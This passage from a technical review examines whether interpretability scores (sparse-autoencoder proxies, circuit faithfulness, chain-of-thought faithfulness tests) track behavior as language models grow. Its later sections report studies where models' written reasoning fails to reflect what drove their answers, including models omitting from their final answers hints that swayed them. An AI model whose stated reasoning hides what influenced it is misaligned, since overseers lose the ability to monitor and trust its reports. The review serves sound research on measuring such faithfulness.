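| Subject model | Connections in the model | Share kept in circuit | Share found in all conditions |
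|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 73.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 50.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 38.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 36.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 27.2% |

Both shares rank the five models in the same order, which is enough to produce a high pooled correlation. But within Pythia-410M, a circuit's relative size barely predicts how much of it recurs across conditions.

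Makou and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in measures of what the circuits do, compared with 3.4 percent for token frequency. They attribute this to model scale, but warn that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences. One such difference is visible in the table, where the 1B model comes before the 410M model because it has fewer layers and attention heads, and so an eighth as many connections. The models also differ in accuracy on the task. Pythia-70M gets 30 to 67 percent of the examples right, while the other four get at least 92.9 percent.

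They report Simpson's paradox in 47 of 80 pairs that match a measure of a circuit's structure with a measure of its function, and in 66 of 80 pairs that match structure with internal representations. The first count is weaker evidence of true reversals than it seems, because their appendix defines the paradox as a change of sign. If two measures are unrelated within models, the sign will change by chance in about half the pairs, or 40 of 80. A count of 47 therefore suggests that the pooled correlations don't carry over to individual models, but it doesn't show that the relationship reverses there.

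Pooling is not always a mistake, because studying the effect of model size requires comparing models. But the 75 circuits provide only five data points about size.

### Picking the striking pair

The more pairs of models a researcher checks, the more likely it is that at least one will show a disagreement. If a proxy and a behavioral measure ranked $n$ models independently, the chance that they agreed on every pair would be $1/n!$. With four models this is 1 in 24, so about 96 percent of such datasets would contain at least one inversion or reverse inversion. An isolated case therefore means little unless we know how many pairs the researcher checked.

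The same applies to layers. In the Pythia log, mongoobi compared three depths and found the clearest disagreement at the middle one. If agreement at each depth were a coin toss, at least one of the three would show a disagreement seven times out of eight. mongoobi reports all three depths, so readers can account for this.

Choosing the most striking result also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the largest of several noisy estimates is often large partly by luck. The first Pythia log's largest gap in patched-loss score barely shrank when mongoobi repeated the measurement, so little of that gap was due to luck.

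### A design that would settle a case

To show that one pair of models is inverted, a researcher needs several SAE seeds for each model and the same test passages for both. The models must differ by more than the noise in both the proxy and behavior, and the two differences must be in conflicting directions. Chanin's formula gives a threshold of 3.93 standard deviations for single runs, about 2.3 for averages of three and about 1.5 for averages of five. A pilot study can show how many runs are enough. In Makou and colleagues' power analysis, detecting small differences in circuit overlap took two to five draws per condition, depending on the model.

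To show that size is responsible, the researcher needs several models from one family, with the same training data, the same tokenizer and layouts as similar as possible. If the proxy and behavior were unrelated, they would rank the models in exactly opposite orders with probability 1 in 6 for three sizes, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. Four sizes are just enough for a result at the 5 percent level, provided the researcher predicted the direction beforehand. A less regular trend would need more sizes, and a second family would show whether the result generalizes.

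The SAEs also have to train until the comparison stops changing, which may not have happened even when the reconstruction score is flat. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens for three subject models. The loss-recovered score came close to its final value early, while several other scores rose and fell as the training data increased. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of features after 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token version, and 29 percent did after 50 million.

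Loss recovered can make training look finished before it is. In one of their SAEs with 16,000 features, it rose only from 0.993 to 0.995 between 5 million and 500 million tokens. But the remaining damage fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of the damage from zeroing the activations, a drop of more than a quarter based on these rounded figures. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an even larger lag in a small model trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction loss leveled off by the 20th pass over the data, while features from different seeds kept growing more alike for more than 1,000 passes.

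A better stopping rule is to increase the training budget until the difference between the subject models changes by less than the variation between seeds, for both the proxy and the behavioral measure. Under this rule, the Pythia runs would have continued past 10 million tokens.

Finally, the researcher should choose the proxy, the behavioral measure, the layer, the rule for setting $k$ and the test text before seeing any results. Three depths, six budgets and the four behavioral measures from the previous section already allow 72 comparisons for one pair of models and one proxy. Other analyses are still worth reporting, but they should be labeled exploratory.

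Such a study is practical for small models. Five sizes with five seeds each require 25 SAEs at each training budget. Chanin's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, trained on 300 million tokens, took about three hours each on one H100 GPU, so 25 would take about 75 hours.

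## Do probe scores and feature descriptions track behavior as models grow?

Variance explained and splice cost both treat the activation as a whole. People who use SAEs often want to find individual concepts, so they also judge an SAE by how accurately a probe can read a concept from its features and how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. Either score can hold steady or rise on a larger model while the features become less useful for changing the model's behavior.

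The clearest disagreement between metrics and behavior is in the appendices of Delisle and Tan. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, probe accuracy hardly moved and description scores rose, but edits to selected features stopped changing the model's choice of verb. However, the editing result for the larger model comes from one SAE, and the three tests used different features.

### Reading a concept and using it

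A probe can read a concept that the model doesn't use, because the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on whether later layers respond to the direction it reads.

Suppose a model stores whether the subject of a sentence is plural along two independent directions, A and B. Along both, the average activation is one unit higher for plural subjects than for singular ones. The noise has a variance of 1 along A and 0.04 along B. If the noise is normal, the best linear probe weights each direction by the difference in averages divided by the noise variance:

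$$w_A = \frac{1}{1} = 1, \qquad w_B = \frac{1}{0.04} = 25$$

This probe is right 99.5 percent of the time, almost entirely because of B. A probe restricted to A would be right 69 percent of the time. If the layers that determine the verb respond only to A, the probe is still just as accurate, but pushing the activation along B does not change the verb, and only 4 percent of a push along the probe's direction goes into A. Larger models have more dimensions that could hold unused copies like B, so probe accuracy could rise with size even if the model's use of the concept stayed the same.

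Descriptions have a similar weakness, because their scores ignore the decoder, while the effect of an edit depends on the decoder and on the layers that follow. If a researcher changes the strength of feature $j$ by $\Delta z_j$, the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is" changes by roughly

$$\Delta z_j \,(\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's direction and $\mathbf{q}$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the activation. A feature could be active on every plural noun, and so be very easy to describe, while $\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$ is close to zero.

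### Three tests on the same models

Delisle and Tan tested probing on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of product reviews, the topic of news articles, and the emotion in short texts. For each task, they chose the 20 SAE features that carried the most information about the labels, averaged each feature's activation over up to 64 tokens, and fitted a logistic regression. The accuracies are averages over the four tasks and five SAE seeds.

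The description test used one SAE per subject model and 100 randomly chosen active features. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, alternated as describer and judge. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a random passage where the feature is active above a random one where it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

The editing test used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Delisle and Tan ran the model on the first sentence and gave a set $J$ of five features the strengths they have in the second:

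$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \sum_{j \in J} \left[ z_j(\text{second}) - z_j(\text{first}) \right] \mathbf{d}_j$$

An edit succeeds if the model now prefers the verb that fits the second sentence. As a control, copying strengths from a sentence where only some other noun changed must not change which verb the model prefers. Delisle and Tan chose the five features from a list of 50 whose deletion most increased the model's loss on Wikipedia text, leaving out features aligned with PC1. They added the features one at a time, each time choosing the one that gave the most successful edits on a separate set of sentences.

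| Subject model | Probe accuracy | Description score (Qwen describes) | Description score (Mistral describes) | Successful edits | SAE seeds for edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 73.7% | 0.723 | 0.704 | 15.6% | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8% | 0.773 | 0.734 | 67.0% | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 79.0% | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.0% | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 0.832 | 0.786 | 77.1% | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.8% | 0.833 | 0.777 | 56.3% | 1 |

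Edit success also falls from 67 percent to zero in SAEs trained with the PC1 bypass. When the list of 50 includes features aligned with PC1, no edit succeeds at either size, so there is no fall.

Probe accuracy differs too little between the two larger Pythia models to count as a rise. It went up on two tasks and down on two, and in the bypass SAEs the average fell from 79.7 to 79.3 percent. While the score on the 20 features stayed nearly flat, a probe on the full activations improved from 83.9 to 86.0 percent, so the gap between them grew from 5.1 to 7.0 points. A probe score on SAE features depends on how clearly the subject model represents the concept as well as on the quality of the SAE, so a better subject model can compensate for a worse SAE.

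The rise in description scores is more convincing because it holds with both pairs of describer and judge. It also holds on a harder version of the test, where the passages that don't activate the feature do activate a similar one. But it applies to randomly chosen features, while the edits used features important to the model's predictions. For the 100 most important features of the bypass SAEs, the score rose from 0.732 to 0.757 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and fell from 0.743 to 0.737 when Mistral did.

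Successful editing measures control rather than preservation of behavior. Splice cost measures preservation, and it more than doubled from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B with the same SAEs used in the description test. This pair is therefore an inversion when description scores are the proxy, even though variance explained got worse along with behavior. A likely reason is that description scores can't measure what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

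### What could produce a zero

A second seed might well move the result for Pythia-6.9B away from zero, because the one Delisle and Tan used for that model also did poorly in Pythia-160M, where it succeeded about 8 percent of the time, half the five-seed average. A second seed seems less likely to raise the result to 67 percent, since three seeds in an earlier version of the test on Pythia-1.4B gave similar results of 29, 32 and 34 percent.

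The test also counts an edit as a failure if it moves the model most, but not all, of the way toward the other verb. In that earlier version, which edited the original activations instead of the reconstructions, the success rate in Pythia-1.4B was zero at half strength, 32 percent at full strength and 73 percent at double strength. If edits in Pythia-6.9B had half the effect they have in Pythia-1.4B, they could fail every time. The zero success rate in Pythia-6.9B could therefore reflect only a moderate loss of control. The average shift in the gap between the two verbs would better measure how much control was lost.

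The choice of candidate features may also matter. The 50 candidates make up 0.6 percent of Pythia-1.4B's dictionary but 0.3 percent of Pythia-6.9B's, which is twice as wide. The features that carry the subject's number could be outside the list, or the larger model's SAE could spread that information over more than five features.

Editing success doesn't decline steadily with size across the Pythia family. Pythia-70M reached 75 percent, well above Pythia-160M. Delisle and Tan also tried a second task, in which the model has to finish a sentence about two people by supplying the right name. Success rose from 0.4 percent in Pythia-1.4B to 3.3 percent in Pythia-6.9B, but the edits barely work at either size. In Gemma, probe accuracy and editing success both fell with size.

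Finally, the probes read sentiment, topic and emotion, while the edits changed grammatical number, so the results can't show that Pythia-6.9B contains a concept that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. To test that, a researcher would have to probe for the subject's number, edit the features that the probe relied on, and repeat this with several seeds at each model size.

### Do features that are easier to describe steer better?

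The description scores above come from only one SAE per subject model, so they can't show whether easily described features generally give more control. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared ease of description with control across 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

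Their interpretability score was the accuracy of automated feature descriptions. To measure usefulness, they steered each model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, based on whether the feature's concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether the text was fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer couldn't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction.

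SAEs with better descriptions tended to steer slightly better. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.298 between description and steering scores, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.42. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, both scores gave the same order for about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for unrelated scores. The correlations within the three models were 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, so pooling the models didn't create the relationship. The correlation depended on sparsity, falling from 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs to about zero or below among those with more than 500 active features.

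They then selected features by their effect on the output, keeping those that caused a large change in the log-probability of the most likely next token when amplified. This roughly doubled the steering scores, but the correlation with descriptions dropped to 0.08, with an interval that includes zero.

This result is evidence that the average quality of an SAE's descriptions doesn't predict how well its best features steer. Wang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the best steering features. But the interpretability score was still an average over the whole SAE, while the new steering score came from a few chosen features, so those features could still be easy to describe. Wang and colleagues also kept the best-scoring subset of features for each SAE, which adds some luck to the steering scores and would weaken any correlation.

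The study has two sizes of Gemma, and the method of selecting features determines which one appears easier to steer:

| Features used | Steering score, Gemma-2-2B | Steering score, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Selected by an earlier method | 0.233 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in log-probability | 0.328 | 0.289 |

All of these scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. Both models' dictionaries also had about 16,000 features, which is seven per activation dimension in the smaller model and fewer than five in the larger. The scores therefore show no clear trend with model size.

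### Benchmarks built for comparisons within one model

In a post accompanying SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues also warn that most of the benchmark's scores are meant for comparing SAEs on the same subject model. They gave this warning after comparing SAEs for a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs for a copy with random weights.

Their example is targeted probe perturbation, where the score depends on how accurate the probes were before the test deleted any features. Suppose the probes are right 95 percent of the time in a large model and 65 percent in a small one, and guessing gives 50 percent. If deleting features reduces accuracy to 50 percent in both, the large model loses 45 points and the small one loses 15. Two equally good SAEs could then get very different scores, and the larger model's would look better.

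Even the ranking of SAE designs can change with the subject model. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing width, were clearly better at removing spurious correlations. They had no such advantage on Pythia-160M, although reconstruction trends were similar in both models. The researchers suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. If so, some of the apparent improvement on a larger model comes from the test starting to work.

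Tests of behavior have the same problem. The benchmark's unlearning test suppresses features to remove dangerous biological knowledge without harming other abilities. The test can only measure the removal of knowledge the model already has, and Gemma-2-2B did well enough for this on only one of the available question sets.

Even within one model, the proxies do not reliably predict results on more practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction but did best on a test of selective editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved description scores and loss recovered for all designs. For most designs, though, it made spurious correlations harder to remove and increased absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has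 taken over some of its cases. These are effects of dictionary width, which often grows with model size.

### The opposite pattern in image models

As image models grow, SAE reconstruction can get worse while the features match human concepts better. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on 100 million image patches. At equal sparsity, reconstruction error was higher for the larger models.

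To measure concept matching, Beattie and colleagues used photographs in which people had labeled objects such as beds and towels. For each kind of object, they found the single feature that best predicted which patches contained it and scored its ranking of the patches by average precision, where 1 is perfect. They also report a normalized probe score, the share of a no-information probe's loss that the best feature removes. The table shows the SAE they selected for the last layer of each model.

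| Parameters in the subject model | Active features per patch | FVU | Mean average precision | Normalized probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 95.1 | 0.294 | 0.203 | 0.434 |
| 86 million | 89.9 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.441 |
| 303 million | 6.5 | 0.703 | 0.319 | 0.403 |

The main comparison of reconstruction uses raw squared error, which can grow simply because larger models have more dimensions or more variance. The first two rows avoid most of this problem because FVU is normalized and their sparsity is nearly equal. Between them, FVU rises by about a fifth and average precision rises by half. The share of object types with a reasonably good feature also rises, from 24.5 to 43.0 percent.

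The largest model is harder to compare with the others. Its selected SAE uses only 6.5 features per patch, which probably accounts for much of its high FVU. Sparsity could differ between models because Beattie and colleagues chose each SAE from a range of training settings by how well its probes fit. The largest model also has the best average precision by a small margin but the worst normalized probe score, even though both measure concept matching.

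This looks like a reverse inversion, with reconstruction as the proxy and concept matching in place of behavior. But concept matching is also a proxy. It shows that a feature activates on beds, but not whether DINOv3 uses that feature or would give the same output after a splice. The models' training may also help explain the result. All three learned to imitate the same larger model, and Beattie and colleagues suspect this led them to learn the same concepts. Models trained separately at each size might not show the same trend.

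An SAE can reconstruct a model's representations well without its features capturing concepts well. Evidence for this comes from medical scans, although the study compared different models instead of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a medical image model and on a copy of it with random weights, using about 910,000 CT and MRI images. Across 32 settings, the SAEs explained 89 to 94 percent of the variance in the trained model and 59 to 92 percent in the random one. When the features were used to classify anatomy, the best SAE for the trained model scored about 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. The SAEs for the random model scored no higher than 0.65, even though some explained more variance than some SAEs for the trained model.

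## Do faithfulness scores for circuits and written reasoning reverse with size?

SAE features describe what a model's activations contain. Researchers use circuits or the model's own written reasoning to explain how it gets from a question to an answer, and they judge both by faithfulness scores. As models grow, some of these scores rise while others fall.

These are all reversals between one proxy and another. None of the studies in this section measures the loss added by inserting a reconstruction into a model, so none can show an inversion.

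### Two scores for the same circuit

An edge in a circuit connects an attention head or feed-forward block to a later one that receives its output. To test a circuit, researchers run the model but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted input. In the copying task that Makou and colleagues studied, the input is five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the same five tokens again, and the model should output the target next. The corrupted input has random tokens in place of the repeated five, so it doesn't indicate which token to copy.

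A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what counts as outside the circuit. Suppose an attention head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them. Edge-level scoring keeps the intact activations on those three edges and corrupts the other 197. Source-level scoring keeps them on all 200, because at least one of the head's edges is in the circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies score whole components this way, which leaves more of the model intact.

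They compared the two scores on each model's core, the edges that their algorithm selected under all five token-frequency conditions. The table shows the percentage of tokens copied correctly, averaged over five conditions and three draws of data.

| Subject model | Core, edge level | Core, source level | Gap (points) | Full circuit, edge level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5 | 51.3 | 21.8 | 41.7 |
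| Pythia-160M | 61.8 | 95.4 | 33.6 | 92.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4 | 98.9 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 41.7 | 99.1 | 57.4 | 93.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4 | 97.4 | 85.0 | 87.9 |

The gap between the source-level and edge-level scores grows with every increase in model size, from 22 to 85 points. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-1B, the source-level score rises slightly while the edge-level score falls by 20 points. Five of the ten pairs of models rank in opposite orders on the two scores, and in all five the larger model has the higher source-level score.

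The 85-point gap applies to the core, an incomplete circuit containing only the edges that the algorithm selects under every condition. Larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes for copying, so the algorithm picks different edges under different conditions and fewer of them reach the core. Adding the edges selected under three or four conditions makes up at least 99 percent of the difference between the core and the full circuit in every model. The full circuits of the four larger models copy 88 to 96 percent of tokens correctly at edge level, so source-level scoring could raise those results by 4 to 12 points at most.

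Model size may not be the only cause of the growing gap, because the pruning threshold also differed between models. The algorithm removes an edge when its effect on the output is below this threshold, which Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model. The threshold was 2.5 times as high for Pythia-1.4B as for Pythia-410M, and in their checks a change of that size made circuits two to three times larger or smaller. It was also 2.5 times as high for Pythia-1B as for Pythia-160M, which has a similar number of edges. The larger model in each pair therefore had a more heavily pruned circuit, which could lower the edge-level score of its core. The number of edges in the model doesn't explain the growing gap, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number but gaps of 47.5 and 85.0 points.

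The choice of algorithm can also reverse the trend. Makou and colleagues ran a second algorithm, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance separately and keeps the highest-ranked edges. With the same number of edges as the original circuits, its circuits copied 24 percent of tokens correctly in Pythia-70M, then 15, 9, 6 and 2 percent in the larger models. From 70M to 160M, accuracy more than doubled with the first algorithm and fell by over a third with the second. The second algorithm can select edges that don't connect into a working path, and in Pythia-1.4B it needed five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. A decline with size can therefore come from the search method as well as the model.

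All of these source-level results come from the copying task. Makou and colleagues repeated the edge-level analysis on subject–verb agreement, but did not repeat the comparison between the two scores.

### Does the answer change without the reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how faithful this text is in Anthropic's assistant models by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed.

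To compare models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters, they used a cheaper test. They asked each question with and without a chain of thought and counted how often the two answers matched:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{\text{without}} = a_i^{\text{with}}\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, and the bracket is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. A high $U$ suggests the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote, so Lanham and colleagues treated it as a sign of less faithful reasoning.

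On seven of eight multiple-choice tests, the 175-billion-parameter model kept its answer more often than the 13-billion one did. On six of the eight, the 13-billion model had the lowest $U$, so the curve was V-shaped. Written reasoning barely improved the smaller models' accuracy, so Lanham and colleagues suspected that those models couldn't yet use it. On addition problems, $U$ rose with model size, and at a given size it was higher for easier problems. They concluded that reasoning is most faithful in models capable enough to use it but not so capable that they can do without it.

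However, accuracy alone can force $U$ to be high. Two correct answers to a multiple-choice question always match, so a model that answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly without reasoning and a share $q$ with it must give matching answers on at least $p + q - 1$ of them. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 96 percent both ways on an easy science test, so at least 92 percent of its answers had to match. On algebra word problems it scored 28 percent without reasoning and 43 percent with it, and these accuracies set no minimum for $U$. Any model that becomes accurate enough without reasoning will look unfaithful on this measure, even if its written steps describe its computation correctly. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that they could not independently observe the model's internal process.

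### Correcting for a favorite letter

A weak model can also have a high $U$ if it picks (A) for every question, because its answers with and without reasoning then always match. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models and corrected for this bias.

They asked each question twice without reasoning, shuffling the answer choices the second time, and measured how often the model picked the same letter. They called this share $N$ and divided $U$ by it. Four invented models answering questions with four choices show the effect:

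| Invented model | $U$ | $N$ | $U/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks (A) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Follows the content, and reasoning changes 40% of its answers | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Follows the content, and reasoning changes 10% of its answers | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

A model that follows the content picks the same option wherever it appears, and after a random shuffle that option keeps its letter a quarter of the time. The model that always picks (A) looks the least faithful of the four before the correction, but afterwards it has the same score as random guessing. Dividing by $N$, which is never greater than 1, can't lower any score. Small models look more faithful after the correction only because the scores of more capable models rise further.

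The correction changed the trend in one family but not in another:

- **Pythia DPO** (six sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) is a version of Pythia trained on human preferences. Its $U$ followed a V-shape with the lowest point at one billion parameters. After the correction the V was much shallower, so a preference for certain letters explains most of the high scores among the smallest models.
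- **Llama 2** (7, 13 and 70 billion) looked less faithful as it grew, both before and after the correction.
- **FLAN-T5** (five sizes, from 77 million to 11.3 billion) had no clear trend either way. Unfaithfulness rose with size only when Bentham and colleagues added FLAN-UL2, a related 20-billion-parameter model.

The Llama 2 result supports the original claim that more capable models depend less on their written reasoning. But it comes from only three model sizes, with at most 500 questions per test, and Bentham and colleagues ran the largest model at reduced precision. On addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was the most faithful, while in Anthropic's models faithfulness fell steadily with size.

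Bentham and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating each score to accuracy across all the models and tests. Accuracy explained 2.5 percent of the variance in $U$ but 74 percent of the variance in the corrected score, which made them doubt that the corrected score measures faithfulness at all.

The correction itself can produce part of that relationship. Suppose several models differ only in the share $a$ of answers they know. They pick (A) when they don't know, and reasoning never changes any of their answers. All of them have $U = 1$, but the corrected score is

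$$\frac{U}{N} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.75a}$$

which is 1.2 for a model that knows 20 percent of the answers and 2.5 for one that knows 80 percent. The corrected score rises with accuracy although the reasoning has no effect in either model. Nor does the low $R^2$ for the original score show that it is independent of accuracy. In a V-shaped pattern, both the weakest and the strongest models score high, and a straight line fits such data poorly.

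### Earlier answers and removable sentences

Evidence from model activations fits the idea that larger models need their written reasoning less on familiar questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, starting at 1.5 billion parameters, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Near the start of the reasoning, the probes were more accurate on larger models, although results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were similar. The gap between what the probes could predict and what a monitor could tell from the written reasoning was smaller in smaller models. The answer can therefore be predicted from the activations early, though the model may not yet have committed to it.

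Training can matter more than size. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. They tested 16 large models, mostly on several hundred examples per task, and six small ones on 100 examples each.

| Subject model | Answer changes, grade-school math | Answer changes, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
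| Six small models (0.8 to 8 billion), average | 55% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 91.3% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion | 92.5% | 35.6% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 88.3% |

Comparing the small models with GPT-5.4 suggests that larger models need their written steps less, but comparing them with DeepSeek-R1 suggests the opposite. The two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 hardly differ. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. However, they also report 89 percent on math for Nemotron-Ultra, which they place outside that group, so training method alone doesn't separate the high figures from the low ones.

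A model can also need its reasoning without needing any particular sentence of it. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 percent of the math problems when it had to answer directly and 96 percent when it could reason first, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer about 1 percent of the time. A test that removes the whole text would therefore show that the model depends heavily on its reasoning, while a test that removes one sentence would show almost no dependence.

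### Do larger models follow an altered step?

Deleting part of the written reasoning tests whether the model needs it. Another test is to change a step and see whether the model continues from the altered version. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) applied this second test to a puzzle where every correct intermediate step is known.

The model tracks four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps and writes the full arrangement after each one. If the boxes contain B, A, C, D after the first swap, Xin might replace the model's line with a valid but incorrect arrangement, such as C, D, A, B. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the text will write C, D, B, A, while one that instead tracks the boxes internally will write B, A, D, C.

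Xin tested 25 open models on 1,800 puzzles each. In all three families with a range of sizes, larger models followed the altered step more often. The rate rose from 27 percent at 1 billion parameters to 98 percent at 12 billion in Gemma 3, and from 7 percent at 1 billion to 73 percent at 8 billion in Llama 3. The table shows instruction-trained Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode turned off.

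| Subject model | Follows altered step | Follows it, where its own earlier steps were correct | Returns to the true arrangement | Solves two-swap puzzles without writing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.8% | 43.5% | 3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.4% | 86.1% | 1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3% | 91.2% | 2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 94.1% | 1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0% | 58.3% |

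This score is also closely tied to ability. Across the 25 models, the rate of following altered steps correlated at 0.99 with the share of puzzles on which the model's own steps were correct up to the change. Xin therefore also looked only at puzzles where those steps were correct, and the rate still rose with size among the 12 models that were reasonably good at the task, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Xin concludes that small models rely less on their written steps even when those steps are correct.

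A simpler explanation is that the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, may have started from the altered line and then made a mistake in a later swap. When its answer didn't follow from the altered step, it almost never returned to the true arrangement. In 55 percent of all runs it wrote some other wrong arrangement, and in 24 percent it gave no readable answer. Checking that the earlier steps were correct doesn't rule out a later mistake.

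Among runs that clearly followed either the altered or the true arrangement, Qwen3-0.6B followed the altered one about 86 percent of the time, and the larger models did so about 98 to 100 percent of the time. This comparison is also biased, because a weak model may be unable to recover the true arrangement even if it ignores the text. Still, much of the rise from 18 to nearly 100 percent probably reflects fewer mistakes rather than greater reliance on the text.

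The larger models' strong reliance on written reasoning is easier to interpret because they usually can't solve the puzzle without writing. With four or more swaps, the 12 better models averaged 4.1 percent correct when they had to answer directly, about the same as the 4.2 percent expected from random guessing. The results may not carry over to tasks that a model can do without writing. Xin also used only one kind of puzzle and one kind of edit, and tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

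Ignoring a wrong step can also be good reasoning. Xin cites a study of 13 models by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal in which errors inserted into mathematical reasoning reduced larger models' accuracy less. A wrong number in a math solution usually conflicts with the question, so a strong model can notice the error and recompute. In the box puzzle, though, the altered arrangement looks as plausible as any other, and the model would have to redo every earlier swap to find the mistake. Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes counts an unchanged answer against the model, even if the model noticed the mistake and corrected it.

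### Disclosing a hint

A model may use every step it writes and still leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me* (March 2026), Young tested 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 685 billion parameters for such omissions. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored it. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, a judge model checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

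The models disclosed between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of hints. Disclosure was very weakly related to size, with an $R^2$ of 0.07 against the logarithm of active parameters per token. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and OLMo-3.1, disclosed 56.3 and 81.0 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, disclosed 84.9 percent.

Twelve models are too few to rule out a real trend. An $R^2$ of 0.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, but by our calculation, the true correlation could be as high as 0.7. The models also come from nine families with different training, which could hide an effect of size within a family. Each model's rate covers only the cases where the hint worked on that model, so the rates are based on different sets of questions.

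The closest thing to a comparison within one family is between OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3.1 32B, and the trend there depends on the judging method. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the disclosure rate rose from 56.9 percent in the smaller model to 81.0 percent in the larger. Young's second method searched the same responses for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, and the rate fell from 80.2 to 71.9 percent.

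The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in the private reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases but in the final answer in only 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A researcher who saw only the final answers would rank the models very differently from one who saw the reasoning.

### Conflicting results or different questions?

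Most of these studies measure different properties:

| Study | What the researchers change | What the score measures | Trend with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
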